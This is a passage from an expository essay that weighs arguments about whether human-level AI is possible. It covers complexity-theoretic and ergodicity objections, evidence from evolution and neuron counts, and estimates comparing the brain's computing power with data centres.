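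The bar is very low. A situation is a string of *n* binary digits, and in each situation only some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours do, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and a program that managed 2 per cent would pass. In symbols, a program A passes if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n),

where B is the set of all behaviours, Bₛ is the set that suits situation s, and ε(n) is the margin over chance. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible in the same sense. Real engineers have worse data and higher ambitions, so van Rooij and colleagues treat the difficulty of her problem as a minimum for theirs.

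The argument that the problem is intractable connects it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different. Labels can follow an exact rule and still look random to anyone who does not know the rule, as a message in a good cipher does.

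Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting program on new strings, and repeat this several times to find the best program. If that program beat chance, the labels would follow a rule. If it did not, they would almost certainly be unpredictable. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may impress people but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of single capacities such as language and perception, and argue that building the parts separately would not help, because a fast way to assemble the parts would be a fast way to build the whole.

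The proof fails where it moves from human behaviour to labelled strings, as Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof uses it on the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail completely on those strings without producing a contradiction. If van Rooij and colleagues required the method to work on every source, the theorem would be correct, but it would show only that some learnable-looking rules are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

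Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged, so learning to label those photographs should also be intractable. But a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would apply equally to sorting dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the pixels.

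A worst-case result does not show that a particular case is hard. Guerzhoy compares the proof with an error about SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a fast method solves it when each condition involves only two variables, so it is an error to conclude that a particular list is hard without examining it. Likewise, a proof that human behaviour is hard to learn has to use facts about human behaviour, which is full of structure. For example, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess.

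Learning methods exploit structure through their *inductive biases*, the kinds of pattern they find most easily. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. The Ingenia Theorem gives no reason to expect that people will never find biases that suit human behaviour as a whole, though perhaps they never will. Children are some evidence that such biases are possible. They learn to talk and act like the people around them from a few years of experience, because they start with a brain that is already good at learning these things.

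Guerzhoy thinks that anyone repairing the proof would first need to define "human-like" precisely, and then find behaviour that matters and cannot be learned. Some human behaviour is certainly impossible to learn from examples. If a person encrypts messages with a secret random key and the key is missing from the data, no method can predict the result. Such cases are easy to construct, but a machine that cannot predict them is at little disadvantage, since other people cannot predict them either. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable.

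His later paper points out that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. Guerzhoy argues that if this were intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. A simpler explanation is that the problem was never intractable. This argument does not apply to the narrower claim about learning from examples, because evolution had no recordings of human behaviour to copy.

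In a 2026 paper on the traps of combining psychology with AI, publicised by Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest again treated the intractability result as established. Guerzhoy has much the stronger argument, because the proof lacks a premise about human behaviour that it needs. Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people. A machine far better than people at chemistry could fail Dr. Ingenia's test because it would often do things that no chemist would do.

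### Can anyone model a person?

Landgrebe and Smith think the obstacle is mathematical. They set out the case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025), and defend it in their 2026 paper. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system: a living body in a natural and social environment. They conclude that no computer will ever have human intelligence, because nobody can construct an adequate model of such a system.

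Landgrebe and Smith define a *complex system* as one whose parts influence one another, which never settles down because energy keeps flowing through it, and whose range of possible states changes over time. A conversation is an example, because each remark changes the context and may change what the speakers want. Mathematicians can model parts of such systems for limited purposes, and Landgrebe and Smith count language models as partial models of this kind, but they deny that anyone could model a whole complex system.

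The most precise part of their argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over time for one case equals the average over all possible cases at one moment. For example, one person who rolls a die ten thousand times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do ten thousand people who roll once each. In an ergodic system, no path stays trapped forever in one region while others stay in another, so one long history is a fair sample of everything the system does. If a process is not ergodic, even a very long record of one history may be a poor guide to the others.

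Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two multipliers is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. They reduce her wealth by 10 per cent over two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round.

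If many players start with £100, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the median player has about 52 pence. A few people with long winning streaks hold nearly all the money, and only about 14 per cent of players have more than they started with. Someone who looked only at the average would recommend the gamble, even though it ruins most players.

Landgrebe and Smith connect this to the way engineers train AI systems, which is to reduce a program's average error on a set of examples. Statistical theory predicts similar performance on new cases, provided that they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from a different distribution, so even excellent results in training and testing don't guarantee that a program will perform well later.

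The gamble does not support such a strong conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but one sentence describes it completely, and a program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and warn players not to keep staking everything. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the example is too simple to carry over to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model, and their conclusion depends on the further claim that complex systems cannot be modeled. The lack of a guarantee of success is also much weaker than a proof of failure. Doctors who trained before 2020 had no guarantee that their training would help with COVID-19, but much of it did.

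Their claim about models is very broad, since they count all of inanimate nature, including the weather, as complex too. Nobody can model the atmosphere completely, and forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks, but forecasts for the next few days are much better than what a person could predict by looking at the sky. To match people, a machine would need partial models as good as people's, and the impossibility of a perfect model does not rule that out.

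Landgrebe and Smith make the same objection to simulating a brain. A simulation from basic physics would need the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all that. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle. It is weaker against a model of neurons and synapses, which leaves out most of those particles, and it doesn't apply to a program that learns without copying a brain.

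They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, and would be no better at forecasting it. That is true, but a person also follows only one path. A simulation that responded to events as well as the original brain did would be just as intelligent, however badly both forecast the future.

Supporters of machine intelligence sometimes reply with a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly find this unconvincing. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes a fixed function, whereas the right response to a situation may change as the world does. These limits mean the theorem cannot prove that AI will reach human level, but they are not proof that it won't.

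The strongest reply to Landgrebe and Smith starts from a point they grant, that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. They call this ability intelligence. A nurse can calm a frightened patient without a mathematical model of the patient, the ward or herself. Since people can act well in a complex world without a complete model of it, a machine does not need one either.

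If Landgrebe and Smith answered that brains manage this because they are complex systems themselves, and that a computer is not one, they would need to show that only a complex system can respond well to another. Their argument about ergodicity does not show this. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of symbols that are absent from their training material. Such failures would support their argument, and anyone can check for them by giving the machines new problems.

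## Evidence from evolution and from differences between natural minds

Natural history may show how hard it is to build a mind, even if mathematics does not settle whether people can do it. Evolution produced intelligent animals without a designer, and people who expect superintelligence argue that engineers should be able to do the same on purpose. They also point out that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, although humans have achieved far more. Finally, they observe that people differ widely in ability, and that human brains evolved under limits on food and head size that no machine faces.

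### From blind selection to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared thinking machines with aircraft in 1976. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought that animal minds should give engineers similar confidence. Chalmers likewise argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the steps that such an argument needs. Slightly simplified, they are:

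1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Step 3 depends on engineers being better at this kind of search than natural selection, as Turing expected. Evolution has huge populations and vast stretches of time, but no foresight. In his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman notes that people mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. He therefore reasons that whatever evolution has done should be no harder for people. But engineers still cannot do everything evolution has done, such as making a bacterium from simple chemicals. Shulman and Bostrom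 concede that step 3 needs separate evidence about how good engineers are. Anyone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the argument from evolution.

Engineers could try to avoid step 3 by rerunning evolution inside a computer, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take. The world holds about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, roughly as many as a fruit fly, and all other animals together have ten times as many neurons as the insects, the total is about 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, depending on how detailed each neuron is. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. A designer could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, and not for traits such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether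 this would reduce it by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and they doubted that the reduction would be enough. Their estimate also covers only one planet, and if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, an engineer might have to simulate a great many planets before one of them produced a mind.

### Why people would exist either way

The main threat to step 2 is the possibility that the Earth was lucky. Shulman explains it by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins navigate by sonar, but people would probably exist even if no animal had it. If sonar almost never evolved, people would expect to find none on their planet, so finding it is good evidence that it evolves fairly easily. Finding intelligence on Earth is not the same kind of evidence, because only intelligent creatures can ask how intelligence evolved, and all of them live where it did. Philosophers call this an *observation selection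 effect*, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places that produced observers.

Suppose that intelligence evolves on either 1 in 10 planets with life or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. From its inhabitants' point of view, the Earth is not a random planet with life. If it were, the fact that intelligence evolved here would settle the question, because that would be 10⁹⁹⁹ times as probable in the first case. Imagine a universe with 10¹⁰⁰³ planets with life. That is far more than astronomers can see, but nobody knows how large the whole universe is.

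| | 1 planet in 10 | 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where intelligence evolves | 10¹⁰⁰² | 1,000 |
| Share of civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |

The inhabitants of the thousand lucky planets could all make Moravec's argument, and they would all be wrong about how easy evolution's task was.

Whether people should still favour the easier case depends on how they ought to reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom use a story to introduce the two leading rules for this. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing this setup.

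Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Waking up in a room gives you no evidence about the coin, since everybody does so whether it lands heads or tails. If you then learn that your room is among the first ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 per cent of people after tails.

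The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. When you wake up, you think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings you back to even odds.

In the planets example, SSA leaves the two possibilities equally likely if the relevant group is all evolved intelligent beings, since they all see the same thing. SIA multiplies the odds for the easier case by 10⁹⁹⁹, the ratio between the numbers of civilisations. This is also the naive answer, and almost no evidence could change it. If biologists found facts that made the harder case a trillion trillion times as likely, the odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁵ to 1 against it.

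Even under SIA, the billions of years intelligence took to evolve on Earth and the lack of any sign of aliens are evidence against minds arising quickly everywhere. But many philosophers find it suspicious that SIA rules out extreme difficulty with almost no need for fossil evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain of it. Philosophers have not settled whether SIA or SSA is right, so the most useful evidence for step 2 also counts under SSA.

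### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Intelligent animals outside the human family are evidence of this kind. Humans could not exist without the animals they evolved from, but they could exist on a planet where octopuses were stupid. Under SSA, octopus intelligence therefore counts in much the same way as sonar. If a trait that humans did not need is found on Earth, the odds of a theory on which all planets like ours have it, relative to a theory on which 1 per cent do, increase by a factor of 100.

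Distantly related animals have developed similar mental abilities independently, which biologists call *convergent evolution*. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The human line split from the elephant line about 100 million years ago and from the crow line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

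Birds also reached their abilities with a brain built differently from a mammal's, which suggests that there is more than one way to arrange neurons into a clever brain. Mammals have a layered cortex, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain packs its cells into clusters, according to an *NSF Workshop Report* on animal intelligence. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) reports that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, although the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut in its shell and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

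Luck may still have played a part in the evolution of intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems may have evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that later made large brains possible. Crows, elephants and people may also have been lucky more recently, if the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs allowed cleverer birds and mammals to evolve. No other lineage reached human-level intelligence. This could mean that the last increase in intelligence is hard to evolve, or that the first species to reach that level takes over the planet and prevents a second from doing so.

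The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that humans' late arrival on Earth suggests intelligence is rare. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another billion, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through that span. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would probably have appeared here much sooner. If it usually takes far longer than a planet lasts, the few planets where it does evolve must still produce it before they become uninhabitable, and many of them will produce it late.

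Carter's model also limits how many unlikely steps there were. A step is *hard* if it would take longer, on average, than the planet's habitable life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a row within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. So of the planets that complete all *n* steps, a share of about 0.8ⁿ does so in the first 80 per cent of the available time. That share is 80 per cent for one hard step, 21 per cent for seven, and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps.

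On the same model, hard steps that succeed tend to be spread out over the whole period. The last one may have produced humans, so it could be recent. A second hard step in the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors split would be a remarkable coincidence, so any others probably came earlier. The origin of life might be one, but AI engineers do not have to reproduce it. The model is moderate evidence for step 2, because it allows for a single very hard step near the end. It is much better evidence that the path from an ape's mind to a human one was short.

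### Three chimpanzees' worth of neurons

Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, though nobody could cite a count. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent developed a way to count neurons. They turn brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, mark the ones that came from neurons, and count the nuclei in samples.

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that brain mass increases faster with neuron count in rodents than in primates. In rodents, mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. In primates, the power is about 1.06, so the brain is only 11 times as heavy. A 1.5-kilogram rodent brain would have 12 billion neurons, while a generic primate brain of that size would have 93 billion. The human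 brain has 86 billion, which is close to the primate figure. Herculano-Houzel therefore calls it a scaled-up primate brain, with no more neurons than expected for its size.

In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she estimates that a chimpanzee has 28 billion neurons and a gorilla 33 billion, so people have about three times as many as a chimpanzee. That ratio is uncertain because the ape figures are predictions and the human figure comes from four men's brains. Goriely calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that four brains only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five older women gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. If a chimpanzee has 28 billion, the ratio could be from about two to three and a half.

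The total number of neurons in the brain cannot alone explain human intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, while people have 16 billion in the cerebral cortex alone. In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel attributes the difference in intelligence to the number of neurons in the cortex. A whale with more cortical neurons than a person would be strong evidence against her theory, and whale counts depend heavily on the method. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of an earlier estimate.

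Human brains may also have a different layout, but the changes are modest. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in people and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Mariana Gabi and colleagues found no increase in its share of neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). The two findings may be compatible, because an area could take up more space without having a larger share of the neurons.

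Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while people, who have about three times as much of the same kind of brain tissue, have landed on the Moon. If the extra tissue made that difference, another modest improvement might take a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. But gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and they have not achieved anything comparable. Herculano-Houzel suggests that because neurons work in combination, adding more may have a larger effect in a brain that is already big, perhaps past some threshold. This may be right, but it is a guess made to explain a single case.

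### How much of the gap is culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has another explanation. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people owe their achievements mainly to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge that each generation inherits, improves a little and passes on. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers had ordinary human brains but did not know the full method, and they ground the fern into flour without taking all the precautions. They ate plenty of it, grew weaker and died.

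Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the idea in 2007 by giving the same problems to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes. They did far better on social problems, especially when they had to learn a solution by watching someone else. This fits Henrich's view that learning from others is what people are unusually good at. It does not show that adults reason no better than apes, because the children were so young.

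History also supports his view. People have had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years, and for nearly all that time they had no farms or writing. The number of neurons therefore doesn't explain the difference between a Stone Age camp and a space programme. So most of the technological gap between chimpanzees, which fish for termites with sticks, and humans, who have built Moon rockets, is weak evidence of how much cleverer one human brain is than one chimpanzee brain.

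The brain still matters despite this objection. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki as if she were their child, and after years of coaching she could say about four words. Other chimpanzees later learned many signs, but none learned to hold a proper conversation. These animals lived among people but could not absorb their culture. Some fairly small change in the brain made humans able to absorb culture, and this had enormous consequences.

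But such a change may bring a large gain only once, because a species that can already accumulate knowledge cannot acquire that ability again. The leap from chimpanzees to people is therefore poor evidence that the next threefold increase would bring another leap. There might be a further threshold above the human level, but the comparison with chimpanzees is not evidence of one. Language models also learn from human writing, so they start with much of the culture that chimpanzees lack. A machine could still absorb more of that culture than one person can. Nobody has time to study every science, and a mind that knew them all could combine discoveries that no single reader has ever seen together.

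### People's differences and the price of a larger brain

Differences among people avoid part of this problem, since people in the same society have access to much the same culture. Their brains are much more alike than those of different species, yet they perform very differently. The chess rating formula predicts that a club player rated 1,600 would score about one point in a thousand games against a grandmaster rated 2,800. Practice explains much of that gap, but it is less likely to explain results from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which tested American children at about 13 and followed them for decades. Even among the top 1 per cent in mathematics, those in the highest quarter were clearly more likely than those in the lowest to later earn science doctorates and patents.

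Brain size accounts for little of the difference in intelligence between people. A 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume explains about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying her rule for species to individuals, and suspects that differences in connections matter more. This mildly supports the case for much smarter machines, because it suggests that a better arrangement of the same parts can make a large difference. However, test scores only rank people and do not measure how far the best mathematician is from the best possible one.

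The reasons human brains stopped growing are stronger evidence that they are not the best possible brains. Neurons use a lot of energy. Herculano-Houzel estimates that every billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day, whatever the species, so a human brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day, or a quarter of the body's energy. Her estimates for human relatives rise from about 30 billion neurons in *Australopithecus* to 62 billion in *Homo erectus* and between 76 and 90 billion in Neanderthals and their predecessors. An ape with 60 billion extra neurons would need another 360 kilocalories a day, and it would probably not have enough hours to eat that much. She thinks cooking removed this limit, because cooked food gives more energy and takes less time to chew.

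A human brain twice the size would need another 516 kilocalories a day, about as much as a lunch. For most of human history, needing that much more food could have meant starving in a bad winter, but the same energy is negligible for a company with a power supply. The birth canal also limits brain size, as AI Impacts noted, and a larger brain may take longer to mature. Natural selection would work against a cleverer brain if it left people with fewer surviving children. Human brains therefore stopped growing at a size that hunter-gatherers could feed and give birth to, which may be far below the size at which more neurons stop being useful.

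Some birds have brain tissue more densely packed with neurons than ours. Parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). No bird has a brain close to the 1.5 kilograms of a human's, and the advantage might shrink at that size. But a parrot's neuron density could not have been tested by evolution in a human-sized brain, because our ancestors' brains already had a different design.

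## Brains and computers compared in speed, size and energy

To compare computers with brains, researchers first estimate how much computing a brain does. They usually measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine can do each second.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

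Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated the brain's computing speed by comparing the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with robot-vision programs. Both detect edges and movement. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries signals about a small patch of the image. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement in one patch, so a whole image took 100 million. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

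The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, and got an estimate a tenth as large. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) calculates that a brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as a retina but up to a million times as many synapses. The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict how individual retinal cells fire need at least 10,000 times as much computing as his estimate, although predicting every signal a cell sends may be harder than doing the cell's job.

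Bostrom used Moravec's figure as the low end of his range in 1998. For the high end, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second through each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. This gave 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. His firing rate was much too high. Carlsmith cites Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of only 1.8 signals a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. With one signal a second, Bostrom's method gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

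Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating how much computing would be enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. One adds up the computing needed to model the brain's parts. Another scales up from a region whose job computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. A third uses the brain's energy supply to find a maximum, and the last compares how quickly brains and computers move information. The amount he sought might be much more than the minimum needed. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better design would need fewer.

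He found the first method the most informative. In outline, it works like this:

1. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each one passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
3. The main effect of a signal is to raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron. A single addition can represent this, which costs 1 FLOP. Allowing 100 FLOP leaves room for details such as the way the effect builds up and fades. The total is then 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
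4. The model must also work out when each neuron fires. Simple models of a neuron need about 100 FLOP/s and detailed ones about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
5. Learning changes the strength of the synapses, and most of the learning rules Carlsmith considered fit within the same range.

The sum of three similar amounts of computation is at most three times the largest. That makes little difference to such a rough estimate, so his overall range is still 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

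The true figure could be higher. If a model of the brain had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrived, it would need at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One neural network that imitates a detailed model of a single cortical neuron uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ such networks would use about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The method could also give far too high a figure, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high, because the chip actually does about 10¹⁴. Like transistors, neurons might work in large groups to do a job that a computer could do in a few steps.

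Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10 per cent. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Many published estimates fall near his range, but most of them also multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, so they would share any error in that approach and add less support than their number suggests.

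### How many brains fit in a data centre

In 2025 the AI company xAI had about 200,000 chips in its Colossus data centre in Memphis, and companies have built larger ones since. A chip of the kind it used most, Nvidia's H100, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision that AI programs use. Together, 200,000 of them could do 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Dividing by the estimates for one brain gives:

| Estimate for one brain | FLOP/s | Brains matched by 200,000 chips |
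|---|---|---|
| Moravec, and the low end of Bostrom's range | 10¹⁴ | 2,000,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 200,000 |
| The top of Bostrom's and Carlsmith's ranges | 10¹⁷ | 2,000 |
| The level Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to exceed | 10²¹ | 0.2 |

The first row equates an instruction with a FLOP, which is only roughly correct. Even so, the data centre has more computing power than one brain on every estimate except the last, which would take five such data centres to match. This makes it hard to argue that computers are too weak to do what a brain does.

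The table counts only arithmetic, but a brain also has to store what it knows. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one brain would need 1,250 chips, and the whole data centre would hold 160 different brains rather than 200,000. Storage was also a problem for the 2005 simulation that took 50 days to cover one second. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran it, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every step. Present AI systems avoid the problem because they need much less storage than a brain and use one stored network to serve many users at once.

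### Computing power is not ability

Supercomputers passed both of Bostrom's estimates of the speed needed for human-level AI before such AI existed. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than double his lower figure, and he noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times his upper figure.

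Bostrom and Moravec offered a partial explanation for why fast supercomputers had not produced human-level AI. The machines were expensive, and scientists needed them for physical simulations. Moravec saw little reason to use a 20-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available for far less. He expected AI to advance when computing power became affordable, and he had predicted that a 10,000-dollar computer would do 10¹³ operations a second by 2020 or 2030. A V100 GPU cost about that much in 2020 and did ten times as many. Neural networks improved greatly once researchers could afford to train large ones, but the software to produce human-level AI on a V100 did not exist.

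Training AI software also takes far more computing than running it afterwards. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. It may therefore be fairer to compare an AI system's training with all the computing a brain does while it grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twenty years comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times as much. But the brain's speed is uncertain, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it would do about three times as much computing in twenty years as GPT-4's training took.

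People also learn from much less data. Genewein and colleagues mention collections of training text that reach three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child of thirteen has heard perhaps 100 million words, so a model trained on such a collection gets more than 10,000 times as much language. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in training, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. These comparisons slightly exaggerate the difference, because children also learn by seeing and touching things, and evolution has already shaped their brains. Even so, children learn from remarkably little data, and nobody knows exactly how.

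This weakness matters most where data are scarce. A doctor may learn something useful from the first twenty patients with a new disease, while a system that needs a million examples would have to wait. It matters less in mathematics or programming, where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers. Engineers have also found ways to get more from the same hardware. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing needed to train a network to a given standard on a well-known image test has fallen by a factor of about three a year. An estimate in FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to ability unless one also knows how good the software is.

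### Copying what a machine has learned

Training is less of a burden for machines than these figures suggest, because a program can be trained once and then copied. A hospital that needs a second surgeon has to find another person who has spent years learning, while a company can copy a trained program in minutes. Moravec observed in 1998 that text and speech programs took months or years to train, but each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Bostrom added that if one AI became outstanding in some field, later ones could load its program or synaptic weights and immediately perform at the same level.

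Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence and expect all six to grow as computers improve. These are exact copying, faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move to a different computer, and rapid sharing of experience. A copy can include everything the system remembers as well as its program, so an operator can pause the system, save it, and start a thousand copies when there is work for them. Identical copies that learn different things can also share the changes to their networks directly. People have to put what they know into words to share it this widely, and much of a craftsman's skill is never put into words.

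Such sharing has limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that records of another agent's actions may not be enough to learn how to act well, because an observer can't always tell which action caused which result. Unlike a thousand doctors, who have different blind spots, a thousand copies of one system will also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poor at checking one another. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has suggested that slow communication helps people because it forces them to form deep, compact ideas about the world and each other. Language models can pick up many of those ideas from human writing, but it is not clear whether this is enough.

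Copying is the best supported of the hardware advantages, because software companies already rely on it. If engineers ever make a program that is as good at chemistry as a first-rate chemist, they can run as many copies of it as they have computers for.
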